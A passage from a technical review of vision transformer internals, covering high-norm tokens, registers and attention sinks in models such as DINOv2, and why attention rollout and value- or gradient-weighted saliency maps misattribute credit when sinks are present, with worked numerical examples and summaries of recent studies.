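Accuracy rose from 55.6% back to exactly 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens appeared in any layer. Although $v'$ is the same for every image, its weight depends on the query. If 80% of a token's attention goes to $v'$, what it receives from the image shrinks to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. A sink with constant content can still control how much a token receives from the rest of the image.

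They also checked how many registers a network needs. In DINOv2-L, they spread the register neurons over several test-time registers and compared the registers' total contribution to the attention output with that of a single register. The cosine similarity was 0.998 for two registers and 0.985 for five. For a model trained with four registers, they built one artificial register by taking the largest entry, positive or negative, in each dimension. Its contribution had a similarity of 0.834 to that of the original four, so trained registers seem mainly to hold large entries, though they may do more than that. Because these comparisons use the same image on both sides, they show that one register can largely reproduce the contribution of several, but not that its content stays constant from image to image.

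In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) compared high-norm tokens within and across images. In the largest DINOv2 model, these tokens had an average length of 434.0, against 57.6 for normal tokens. Two high-norm tokens in the same image were 3.1 degrees apart on average, compared with 72.8 degrees for patch tokens in general. Across 500 images, the average high-norm vectors were only 5.5 degrees apart. The researchers concluded that these tokens "primarily contain no input information".

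Wang and colleagues also predicted the shared direction from the network's weights, without using an image. If you repeatedly multiply almost any vector by the same matrix, it turns towards one fixed direction, and its length grows rapidly if the matrix stretches vectors in that direction. They suspected that the stack of layers does something similar, and approximated each layer by a matrix. They assumed an input with only one token, whose attention weight is always 1, ignored the rescaling in layer normalization, and fitted a matrix to the MLP's response to 100,000 random inputs. They then multiplied the matrices of successive layers and calculated the product's leading left singular vector, which is the output direction of greatest stretching. After layer 20, this direction was very close to that of the actual high-norm tokens.

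The method based on this result, also named SINDER, fine-tunes the network so that each defective token resembles a weighted average of its neighbours. To preserve the rest of the model, it adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices, which determine how strongly each matrix stretches different directions. Fine-tuning took about six hours on one graphics processor with 30,000 images, far less than retraining the model with registers.

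### The case for image content

Two very long vectors can differ substantially even when the angle between them is small. For example, two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length about 42, nearly three quarters the length of a normal token. Even if the weights predict the main direction of a high-norm token, the rest of the token could still contain a good deal of information about the image.

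Lappe and Giese also found a token that was nearly constant across images in the largest DINOv2 model with registers. This token, one of the registers, had by far the highest norm for every image. At the input to the last layer, its average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989, an angle of under 3 degrees. But this similarity came mostly from a few dimensions with very large values. Layer normalization shrank those values before the tokens entered the attention block, and the learned maps that produce keys and values can discard what remains of them.

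Suppose, for illustration, that the register has one entry of 1,000, the same for every image, and 1,000 other entries of about 1 in size that are unrelated between images. The cosine similarity between two images is then about 1,000,000/1,001,000, or 0.999. Dividing the whole vector by its standard deviation would barely change the similarity, because the entries would keep their proportions. But layer normalization also multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor. If these factors reduce the large entry to 10 and leave the others alone, the similarity drops to about 100/1,100, or 0.09, and the attention block receives clearly different vectors for the two images.

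Lappe and Giese use these constant dimensions to explain why earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether the tokens carry image content. Wang and colleagues compared the raw vectors, where the constant dimensions dominate the similarity, while Darcet and colleagues trained classifiers, which can learn to ignore those dimensions. A cosine similarity near 1 therefore does not rule out image content, but showing that the content is there requires other evidence.

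Jiang and colleagues used classification probes to predict an image's ImageNet class from single tokens in DINOv2-L. The probes were 84.5% accurate with an outlier token, 73.3% with a token from the centre of the image and 85.6% with the class token. Accuracy with a test-time register was also 84.5%. With 1,000 classes, a probe on a vector that never changed would get about 0.1%. A test-time register starts as zeros, so it must have gathered this information from the image as it passed through the network. The claim that high-norm tokens contain essentially no input information is therefore wrong, at least for this model.

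This information may duplicate what the class token already has. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* trained classifiers on the class token together with the average patch token, and then added the four registers. Accuracy went from 82.28% to 82.12% for the small DINOv2 model, from 85.07% to 84.92% for the base model and from 86.62% to 86.74% for the large one, so the registers added almost nothing. Such redundancy would explain why probes can read the class of an image from a register even though the network can still classify the image when researchers fix the registers at their averages. But fixing the registers measures what the network can do without, which may differ from what the intact network uses. If the class token can get the same information by another route, accuracy will survive even when the network loses a route it normally relies on.

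ImageNet accuracy is also a poor test for information that has little to do with an image's class, such as lighting. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) broke DINOv2's token vectors down into a dictionary of simpler features, some of which were active only on registers. These features responded to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style, rather than to particular objects.

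*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) tested this more directly, using linear probes to predict an image's average colour from DINOv2's averaged patch tokens. Adding the four registers raised the share of variance explained from 0.735 to 0.820. With the full set of patch tokens, adding the registers raised it from 0.573 to 0.663, but registers shuffled between images brought no average gain, so the probe must have used something specific to each image's registers.

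They also trained a decoder to reconstruct images from patch tokens and registers, then replaced the registers while keeping the patches and decoder fixed. When the new registers came from a recoloured version of the image, the reconstruction's average colour shifted towards that version. In another test, the registers came from a different image, for example a lobster when the patches showed a dog. The reconstruction's brightness moved towards that of the other image in 19 of 20 cases, and a measure of sharpness did so in all 20. A decoder given only registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects and layout.

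This is the best evidence that registers contain information beyond the class of the image. It does not show that DINOv2 itself uses the information, because the researchers trained the decoder specifically to read the registers. The pixel error in reconstruction also fell by only about 3% on ImageNet.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, offer weaker support from models without trained registers. They transformed the features, then measured how smoothly a test-time register's values vary from one dimension to the next. This smoothness correlates moderately with how much of the image consists of broad, gradual variation. But the order of the dimensions has no spatial meaning, so the correlation doesn't directly show that a register contains the layout of a scene.

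The evidence is easiest to explain if these tokens have two parts. A large, nearly constant part attracts attention and stabilises the computation, and a fixed value can replace it for classification. A smaller part varies with the image and contains information about the image's class and overall appearance. Neither part describes the patch where the bright spot appears.

### Sparse autoencoders on registers and outliers

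Varma and colleagues propose instead that registers contain high-level concepts and high-norm patch tokens contain background and texture. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few active features in a large dictionary. Researchers can inspect these features one at a time, or switch them off and observe the effect. They trained separate autoencoders on registers and on high-norm patch tokens from the eighth layer of two small DINOv2 models, one with registers and one without.

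The choice of model undermines the comparison. As noted earlier, the small DINOv2 model seems to have no true outliers on ImageNet. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* also found that the small model's highest-norm tokens do not favour redundant areas, unlike the giant model's. The "outlier" autoencoder was trained on the top 2.37% of patch tokens by norm, so it probably learned from fairly ordinary patches.

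Another problem is that the feature descriptions are based on image pixels. Varma and colleagues retrieved the image patches on which each feature was most active and had a vision-language model, Gemma 3, describe them. Given a small piece of background, such a model can describe little except background and texture, but the probes and the typographic experiment show that a real high-norm token has lost much of that local content. The researchers also compared the features with CLIP's text concepts and found agreement with the descriptions, but this does not show that the selected tokens are outliers.

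To test how much the features matter, the researchers switched off the five most active ones, rebuilt the tokens from the remaining features and ran the rest of the network. They measured how far the cosine similarity to the original representations dropped, then did the same with the five least active features.

| Features switched off | Top five | Bottom five |
|---|---|---|
| Register features | 48.17% | 47.05% |
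| Features of the highest-norm patches | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| Control: all tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| Control: all tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

The researchers conclude that register features are about 150 times more important than outlier features, but switching off the most active register features does nearly the same damage as switching off the least active ones. If the features mattered because of the concepts they represent, switching off the most active ones should do much more damage.

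The design of the autoencoders may explain this result. According to the study's training summary, six features are active on each token. If "bottom five" means the five weakest of these, the top five and bottom five share four features. If it means the weakest in the whole dictionary, most of them were already at zero, and switching them off does nothing. The damage would then come from replacing the registers with imperfect copies, since the specialised autoencoders' copies had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. A fair control would insert the copies with all their features intact.

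Imperfect copies could also explain much of the 150-fold difference. All the patches can attend to the registers, so corrupting the registers can disturb the entire image, but corrupting about one in 42 ordinary patches should barely change the others.

Varma and colleagues noticed the near-equality and argue that the drop depends on how severely the registers are disrupted rather than on which features are removed. When they replaced the registers with averages one at a time, the first replacement had almost no effect, but the second reduced the similarity to about 0.50. After that, the same five features dominated for every image. They infer that the model can function without one register but not without two, and that the registers generally stabilise it. This fits the theory of a constant bias better than it fits the study's main claim about concepts.

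Another possible cause of the abrupt fall is that the second register replaced happened to be the important one. In the giant model, a single register holds all the enormous entries, and the small model may work similarly. Replacing the registers in a different order would test this. The result also contrasts sharply with the earlier experiment on a small DINOv2 model, in which fixing all four registers at their averages in every layer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, that experiment measured classification rather than similarity, and the two studies may have calculated the averages differently. Cosine similarity can also fall a long way when only a few very large dimensions change, so a drop to 0.50 does not necessarily mean that half of the information about the image is gone.

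## Attention rollout when some tokens absorb attention

A last-layer attention map shows which tokens the class token attends to at the end of the network, when a token may hold little information from its own patch. Attention rollout is meant to trace attention back through every layer to the input patches. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed it for language models, where tokens in higher layers have already mixed, so attention to one of them is no longer attention to a single word. Rollout relies on a simple model of how tokens mix, and attention sinks violate that model in several ways.

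### Deriving rollout

Let $A_\ell$ be the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. Its row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to all tokens. Rollout assumes that the attention block adds to each token a weighted average of the tokens themselves, rather than of their value vectors. With the residual connection, the tokens $X_\ell$ after the layer are then

$$X_\ell = X_{\ell-1} + A_\ell X_{\ell-1} = (I + A_\ell)\,X_{\ell-1}$$

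where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $I + A_\ell$ adds up to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix and then multiply the results from the last layer to the first:

$$\tilde{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L\,\tilde{A}_{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}_1$$

The first layer's matrix is on the right because it acts on the input first. The rollout map is the class token's row of $R$ without the class token's own entry, which leaves one number per patch.

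The product is easier to understand as a random walk from the class token after the last layer back to the input. At each layer, the walk stays at its current token with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses its next token, possibly the same one, with probabilities equal to the current token's attention weights in that layer. A patch's value on the rollout map is the probability that the walk ends there. In a 12-layer network, the walk uses the attention weights in six layers on average, and only one walk in 4,096 never uses them.

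*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) describes this product as a time-dependent Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current position and whose probabilities change from step to step. If a process repeats the same attention matrix, it usually settles into a steady state, a set of probabilities that a further step leaves unchanged. The paper also shows that adding the identity keeps this steady state but slows the approach to it. In rollout, each layer therefore moves the probabilities part of the way towards its own steady state, and the first layer of the network acts last.

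### A twelve-layer example

In an invented example, a network has 12 layers and 197 tokens: the class token, a sky patch that acts as the sink, 40 dog patches and 155 other background patches. In the top six layers, every token gives 0.6 of its attention to the sink and 0.3 to the dog (0.0075 per patch). The other 156 tokens share the remaining 0.1, or about 0.0006 each. In the lower six layers, every token attends equally to all 197.

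Let $m$ be the probability that the walk is on the sink. In each of the top six layers, half of $m$ stays there. Attention redistributes half of the walk's total probability and sends 0.6 of that half to the sink, so

$$m' = 0.5m + 0.3$$

Starting from zero, $m$ rises to 0.300, 0.450, 0.525, 0.563, 0.581 and 0.591. In the lower layers the sink receives no more than any other token, and the rule becomes $m' = 0.5m + 0.5/197$. After six of these layers,

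$$m = \frac{0.591}{64} + \frac{63}{64}\cdot\frac{1}{197} \approx 0.0092 + 0.0050 = 0.0142$$

An average token ends with 1/197, or 0.0051, so the sink ends at 2.8 times the average. A dog patch has 0.0074 after the top six layers but ends within 1% of the average.

In the last-layer attention map of the same network, the sink is 80 times as bright as a dog patch, and a dog patch is almost 12 times as bright as the background. Rollout greatly reduces the gap between the sink and the other patches, but it also removes nearly all of the contrast between the dog and the background. On a scale where the sink is 100%, the dog patches are at 36% and the background is at 35%. Even with the sink hidden, the dog is only 2% brighter than its surroundings, a difference that small variations in a real network could easily obscure. A deletion test would not detect the lost contrast, because it uses only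 the order of the patches, which is the same on both maps.

The result depends heavily on which layers the sink is active in and on what the other layers do. The table gives each final value as a multiple of the average token's value.

| Attention pattern | Sink | Dog patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink in the top six layers, uniform attention below | 2.8 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| The same, but tokens in the lower layers give half their attention to themselves and spread the rest evenly | 21.5 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
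| Sink in all 12 layers | 118 | 1.48 | 0.13 |
| Sink in the lower six layers, uniform attention above | 116 | 1.47 | 0.14 |

Each layer of uniform attention halves the differences in weight between tokens that the layers above it created. A sink near the output therefore fades from the map, while the same sink near the input dominates it. If tokens in the lower layers attend mainly to themselves, a sink near the output stays bright because weight tends to remain on the same token.

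Sinks tend to appear late. Lu and colleagues could typically detect them from layer 13 in CLIP and from layer 20 in DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers. If attention were uniform in all the earlier layers of DINOv2-L, each would halve the sink's excess, and about 19 halvings would shrink it to roughly a millionth of the total. Attention in real networks is not uniform, so a bright spot may well survive, but its brightness depends mostly on the layers before the sink formed.

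The share of 0.6 is high for the smaller models researchers have measured. In *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, Parodi and Segado (2026) found that the share of the patches' attention going to registers in the small DINOv3 model rose gradually from the middle layers to 28.7% in the last layer. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that 25.6% of the class token's last-layer attention went to registers in the base-size DINOv2 model and 30.6% in the base-size DINOv3 model. With a share of 0.3, the sink in the first row of the table would end at 1.9 times the average.

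Parodi and Segado also found that, in the small DINOv2 model without registers, the class token received 20% to 36% of the patches' attention throughout the network. A sizeable part of the walk would then end at the class token. Because the map leaves out that token's entry, much of the attention can go to a sink that never appears as a bright spot.

### Credit for a patch that the network has overwritten

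In the main example, 0.0092 of the sink's final 0.0142 comes from walks that reached the sink in the upper layers and stayed there through all six lower layers. These walks account for the sink's entire excess over the average. Rollout attributes them to the patch of sky because the identity term treats whatever remains at a position as the content that was there before.

Attention rollout assumes that each token still represents its original image patch. This is wrong at a sink, where the network has overwritten much of the patch's local content. Part of the replacement comes from an MLP, and rollout has no term for MLPs. Suppose an MLP adds a vector of length 400 to a token of length 50. The original vector is only an eighth as long as the added one, yet rollout treats the token as unchanged. If the patch shows sky, rollout would credit the sky with what the MLP added, even if the attention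 weights were exact.

Rollout also ignores value vectors. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found that these are unusually short for certain patches in DINOv2-L. If a sink's value vector is a tenth as long as the others, an attention weight of 0.6 gives the sink only 13% of the summed lengths of the weighted value vectors, but rollout still uses the full 0.6. Methods that weight attention by values, gradients or relevance try to correct this.

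The equal split between attention and the residual connection is another approximation. Rola (2026) points out in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* that DINOv2 multiplies each dimension of a block's output by a learned factor, so the true proportions differ from one half. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advised caution in reading the weights, because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

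### When every token gives nearly the same map

In the example, the starting token has almost no effect on where the walk ends. All tokens attend alike in each layer, so once a walk has moved, its probabilities no longer depend on where it started. Only one walk in 4,096 never moves. A rollout map for the class token would therefore be almost identical to one for a dog patch or a patch of grass.

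Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, give a general form of this result. They use the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how far apart the two most different rows of a matrix are:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

It is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two rows have no overlap. In the example it is 1/4,096. Biccari and colleagues prove that every row of an $N$-token rollout matrix lies close to the average row $v$:

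$$\sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \le 2\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,\kappa(R)$$

With the sink active in all 12 layers, the coefficient is still 1/4,096, but the map is not flat, because every row puts about 0.6 on the sink. A small coefficient means that the map mostly shows which positions collect attention from everywhere, and very little that is specific to the class token. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout to describe how attention spreads, and say that it is not a faithful attribution of the complete model.

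Rola measured the coefficient for DINOv2 models with registers on 512 photographs, using only the attention among patches. When the rollout was averaged over the photographs, the coefficient was 0.093 in the small model, 0.075 in the base model and 0.0022 in the large model. Averaging over images can only lower the coefficient, so single images may have higher values, but in the large model an upper bound for single images averaged only 0.065.

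Rollout therefore implies that the patch tokens of DINOv2-L end up nearly identical, but they work well for outlining objects and estimating depth, which requires them to differ from place to place. Rola concludes that the differences must come from the parts of the network that rollout omits: the value projections, the MLPs, the normalization and the learned scaling of each block. This is strong evidence against using rollout to trace where a token's content came from, and it comes from a model whose registers had already taken over the role of the high-norm patches.

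Language models offer an extreme case. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that rollout put nearly all of its weight on a few unimportant tokens, in a pattern that looked similar across texts. Models that generate text from left to right block attention to later tokens, which leaves the first token with nothing but itself to attend to. Once the walk reaches the first token, it cannot leave. If every other token gives the first one 0.6 of its attention, the walk avoids it with probability 0.7 per layer, and after 12 layers 98.6% of the probability is on the first token. A sink in a vision transformer is easier to leave, because an image patch can attend to every other token.

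Liang and colleagues split the product into terms by the number of attention steps, from zero to the number of layers. The term with one attention step, which is the average of all the layers' attention matrices, had the weakest sinks, and the term with two steps already had stronger ones. They suspect that the terms with many steps carry little useful information. Rollout gives most of its weight to such terms, because the number of possible paths is largest when about half the layers contribute an attention step.

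### ASAP and the sink as an attractor

*ASAP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the walk's tendency to end at sinks to speed up a trained vision transformer by merging background patches partway through the network. It multiplies the half-attention, half-identity matrices one layer at a time until the entries in some token's column add up to more than a set threshold, which indicates that walks from many starting points end at that token. It then takes the token with the largest entry in the class token's row as the sink and compares every other token's row with the sink's row. Tokens with similar rows count as background, and ASAP merges the group closest to the sink into a single token.

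Its product runs in the opposite order to rollout:

$$P = \tilde{A}_1\,\tilde{A}_2\cdots\tilde{A}_t$$

Lee and colleagues describe row $i$ of $P$ as the distribution of tokens that information from token $i$ reaches, but the product doesn't have that meaning. Suppose that token $i$ attends to token $k$ in layer 1 and $k$ attends to token $j$ in layer 2. Information flows from the token that receives attention to the token that gives it, so $k$ passes information to $i$ in layer 1 and receives information from $j$ only in layer 2. No information travels between $i$ and $j along this path, in either direction. Under rollout's assumptions, column $i$ of the ordinary rollout matrix shows where token $i$'s information goes.

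$P$ is more accurately seen as a summary of chains of attention in which the latest layers act last. Since sinks form in later layers, this order makes them stand out. In the main example, the sink's entry in the class token's row is 0.591 in ASAP's order and 0.0142 in rollout's, with the same 12 matrices. Lee and colleagues call the sink a "mass-accumulating attractor", which describes its behavior in their product well. In rollout, the sink gathers probability in the upper layers but loses most of it on the way to the input.

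On ImageNet, ASAP lowered the accuracy of a base-size DeiT model only from 81.80% to 81.68% while the model processed 48% more images per second. A version that used the attention of a single layer scored 79.43%, and one that replaced the sink with a random token scored 77.64%. The classifier evidently doesn't need separate tokens for many patches that behave like the sink, as expected if sinks form on plain, repetitive background. But good pruning does not make $P$ a faithful heat map, because ASAP uses the matrix only to group tokens, not to measure how much a patch contributed to an answer.

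### How rollout performs in tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer language model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for plain attention. Correlations with a second measure, the gradient of the output with respect to each word, were closer, at 0.54 and 0.46. The evidence for rollout was weaker on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model tested on film reviews, where the correlations with gradients were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for plain attention.

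In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They could apply rollout to only one of their eight models, a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, because the others have no class token.

Rollout was the most stable method on that model. Its sensitivity score under slight changes to the image was 0.090, where lower is better. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the model's confidence, was next at 0.186. But rollout was poor at finding objects. Its brightest point fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images. A random point would do so in about 61%, because the boxes are large and usually central. Nishankar and colleagues describe the maps as nearly flat, with much of the weight on background.

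The main example would produce such a map, which is stable because it barely depends on the image's content. However, the benchmark did not include a check for sinks or high-norm tokens in its ViT-Base, so the cause is uncertain. Uniform attention in the lower layers would flatten a rollout map even without a sink.

A flat map can still be faithful. RISE's maps were flatter than rollout's, with a concentration score of 0.023 against 0.126. Yet RISE had the best result for this model (0.089) and rollout the worst (−0.120) on a test that removes pixels in order of importance and compares their importance scores with the changes in the output. The benchmark's statistical analysis found no reliable differences between methods on this test across models, and it did not include rollout, so rollout's last place is only weak evidence against it.

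Rollout did much better in an industrial study. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a tiny vision transformer on wafer maps, simple 64-pixel images that mark the faulty chips on a silicon wafer. Their deletion test set pixels to zero and scored the model's average confidence, where lower is better. Rollout scored 0.221, and a random order scored 0.480. Over three training runs, rollout averaged 0.211 and last-layer attention 0.367, so following the attention through the layers helped considerably. RISE did better than both, at 0.093, but needed 4,000 runs of the model per image.

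The result depends on how the test removes the pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred them instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score rose to 0.693, worse than the 0.559 of a convolutional network with a gradient-based method. They argue that zero is the natural choice for wafer maps, where it stands for empty background, and that blurring can leave traces of a compact defect. Both points are reasonable, but the strong result then applies only to wafer maps tested by setting pixels to zero.

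On MVTec, a set of photographs of products with and without defects, rollout scored 0.770 and RISE 0.656, even when removed pixels were filled with zeros. But rollout's maps overlapped with the hand-marked defects more than those of any other method and model compared, at 0.244 against 0.116 for RISE on the same transformer. Jia and colleagues conclude that the maps located the defects but did not correctly rank the pixels the model used. The test may also be partly responsible, because the model had to tell defective products from good ones, and a blanked-out area can look like a defect. That would keep the model's confidence high no matter which pixels the researchers removed. They trained only one model of each type on this dataset.

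Neither experiment shows how sinks affect rollout, because the study did not measure token norms. For most defect types, the wafer rollouts had recurring bright spots near the wafer's edge. Jia and colleagues attribute these to the transition between wafer and background. This is plausible, but high-norm tokens also often appear in plain border patches. Checking the norms at those positions would help distinguish the two explanations.

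### Rollout with and without registers

There seems to be no published comparison of rollout maps from the same model with and without registers. Darcet and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* use attention maps from single layers to show what registers change. Rola comes closest, testing the individual attention matrices of the base DINOv2 model with and without registers.

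That test takes the two tokens whose attention differs most and checks whether each attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. If so, a standard estimate of how much the layer mixes tokens in rollout is exact. Among patches alone, the condition held in 99.9% of cases with registers and 99.95% without. Among all tokens, it held in 83.8% with registers and 97.4% without. Registers therefore change the matrices that rollout multiplies, but the test does not measure the effect on the finished map.

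The main example suggests that, in a network with the same attention pattern, registers would give rollout a cleaner map that is hardly more informative. If the sink is a register instead of a patch of sky, the arithmetic stays the same, but the map leaves out the register's 0.0142, so the bright spot in the sky disappears. The dog is still only 2% brighter than the background, because the lower layers, not the sink, reduced its contrast.

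The test-time registers of Jiang and colleagues would allow a fair comparison of rollout maps with and without sinks in the image. They move the sinks out of the image without retraining the network, whereas two separately trained models could differ in many other ways. Moving the sinks left OpenCLIP's accuracy unchanged, so any large change in its rollout map would come with almost no change in its performance.

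## Saliency that weights attention by values, gradients or relevance

Another way to deal with bright background patches is to change the explanation instead of the model, scoring each token by what it passes on as well as how much attention it draws. Suppose the class token gives 0.6 of its attention to a sink in the sky, 0.1 to a patch on a dog and 0.002 to each of 150 background patches. The sink's value vector has length 0.1, and all the others have length 1. On the attention map, the sink is six times as bright as the dog patch. But the sink adds a vector of length 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the head's output, while the dog patch adds one of length 0.1. On a map of these contributions, the dog patch is the brightest, and the sink is 60% as bright.

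The sink is still 30 times as bright as its surroundings in the map, because each background patch contributes only 0.002. The correction works only to the extent that the sink's value vector is short, and its length varies between models and even between heads of the same model.

### Contributions instead of weights

The idea comes from research on language models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of an attention head as a sum with one vector per token:

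$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the expression in brackets is the value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. They measured the contribution of token $j$ by the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$.

They applied this to BERT, a language model that puts a separator token after each passage of text. The separator gets a large share of the attention but contributes little. The more attention it got, the shorter its vector $f(x)$ tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Earlier researchers had suspected that BERT attends to the separator when a head has nothing useful to collect, and the short vectors support this.

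Length alone can mislead, however, because vectors in a sum can cancel. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, also point out that a few dimensions with very large values can dominate a length. They score each vector by how close it lies to the output $y$, adding up absolute differences so that large entries count for less than they would if squared:

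$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_k\|_1)}$$

$T_j$ is the vector that token $j$ contributes to the output, including the residual connection when the output is at token $j$'s own position. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (2, 1), (0, 3) and (0, −2), which add up to an output of (2, 2). Their shares are 31%, 41% and 28% when measured by length, but 75%, 25% and 0% when measured by closeness to the output.

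The zero is debatable, because removing the third vector would change the output considerably, to (2, 4). Sinks may well behave like this third token. In experiments on language models, *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the value vector of a sink points away from those of ordinary tokens. In heads with short outputs, setting the sink vector's length to zero turned the output towards the ordinary tokens' shared direction. A sink with a small value can therefore counteract weak contributions from other tokens, and a score that discards opposing vectors will miss this effect.

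### Sinks with short values and sinks with ordinary ones

Darcet and colleagues found the first sign that values can filter out artifacts in vision models when they ran the object-finding method LOST on the keys, queries and values of an OpenCLIP model without registers. On their example image, the maps made from keys and queries showed the artifacts as background spots, but the map made from values was clean. They suggest that the outliers lie in the null space of the value projection, the set of vectors it maps to zero.

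This would also explain why such a sink has a short value vector. In the earlier example of a token with one enormous entry, layer normalization shrank the other entries to about 0.1, compared with about 1 in an ordinary token. If the value projection gives no weight to the enormous entry, only the shrunken entries contribute, and the value vector is about a tenth of the usual length.

The observation comes from visual inspection, and Darcet and colleagues left its cause for future work. It probably doesn't hold for all models. When they ran LOST on the values of DeiT-III, the score more than doubled once the model had registers. That would be surprising if the values were already free of artifacts, although the versions with and without registers came from separate training runs.

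*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) found two kinds of sink in large DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models. "NOP-like" sinks (for "no operation") pass on almost nothing. Setting such a sink's value to zero, or replacing it with the value of a sink from another image, hardly changed the final patch tokens. "Broadcast-like" sinks send a shared update to the other tokens, and setting their values to zero changed the final patch tokens substantially. In DINOv2-L, only a small subset of heads had sinks.

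Weighting attention by values would dim the NOP-like sinks and leave the broadcast-like ones bright, which correctly shows what each token passes on. But the final patch tokens also changed when the researchers removed the attention to a NOP-like sink. If a sink with 0.6 of the attention disappears, softmax multiplies every other weight by 1/0.4, or 2.5. The sink was limiting how much came in from the rest of the image, and a map of contributions cannot show this.

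The same split occurs in models that answer questions about images. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), image sinks in several model families took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changed the vector's direction, leaving a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to the original. *VisiPruner* (2025) also found unusually small value vectors at image sinks. In some layers of Gemma-4, however, where tokens can attend only within a limited window, the sinks had values of ordinary size and supplied most of the output. Removing them reduced the similarity to between 0.02 and 0.67. A value-weighted map would still show the sinks as bright in those layers, correctly reflecting their contribution to the output.

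A bright sink on such a map is still not evidence about the pixels at that location. Its value may be nearly the same for every image, as *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) suggests for CLIP's sinks, or it may summarise the whole scene.

### Attention times gradient

A value-weighted map doesn't depend on which class the model predicts. Chefer and colleagues designed their method to explain one chosen class:

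1. Start with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step in proportion to the inputs' contributions. This gives every attention weight in every layer a relevance $R$.
2. Calculate the gradient $\nabla A$, which is how fast the class score changes as each attention weight changes.
3. Multiply the two entry by entry, set negative results to zero, and average over heads.
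4. Add the identity matrix for the residual connection, multiply the matrices of all layers as in rollout, and take the class token's row.

For each layer, this gives the matrix

$$\bar{A} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot R)^+\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign means that negative entries become zero. A simpler method by the same researchers, GAE, uses the attention weights $A$ in place of $R$.

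It is easiest to see in GAE what happens to a sink. A head's output is $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$. If $g$ is the gradient of the class score $s$ with respect to $o$, then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i} = g \cdot v_i, \qquad a_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i} = a_i\,(g \cdot v_i)$$

So attention times gradient is also a value-weighted map, but it counts only the part of the value vector that raises the class score. It dims a sink with a short value, keeps one whose value supports the class, and removes one whose value opposes it. The original method counts short values twice, because both $R$ and $\nabla A$ shrink with the value vector. In the opening example, if both values point equally towards the class, the sink would be about 6% as bright as the dog patch, although it contributes 60% as much.

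Neither version captures the sink's influence on the other weights. The gradient treats each attention weight as if it could change alone, but softmax makes them compete. If $z_i$ is the score that softmax turns into $a_i$, the full effect is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_i} = a_i\,(g \cdot v_i - g \cdot o)$$

Suppose the sink has 0.6 of the attention and a value of zero, the dog patch has 0.1 and $g \cdot v = 1$, and the background adds nothing to the class score. Then $g \cdot o$ is 0.1. Raising the dog patch's pre-softmax attention score increases the class score at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, and raising the sink's lowers it at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The sink has two thirds as much influence as the dog patch, but its attention times gradient is zero.

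Like rollout, these methods can also highlight the wrong location. If a sink in the sky passes on information about the dog that it collected in earlier layers, they can still assign much of the credit to the sky.

### Changes in length and direction

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, add token lengths explicitly. Their method, TokenTM, compares each token $e_j$ with the vector $\tilde{e}_j$ that the value and output matrices make from it, and computes a weight

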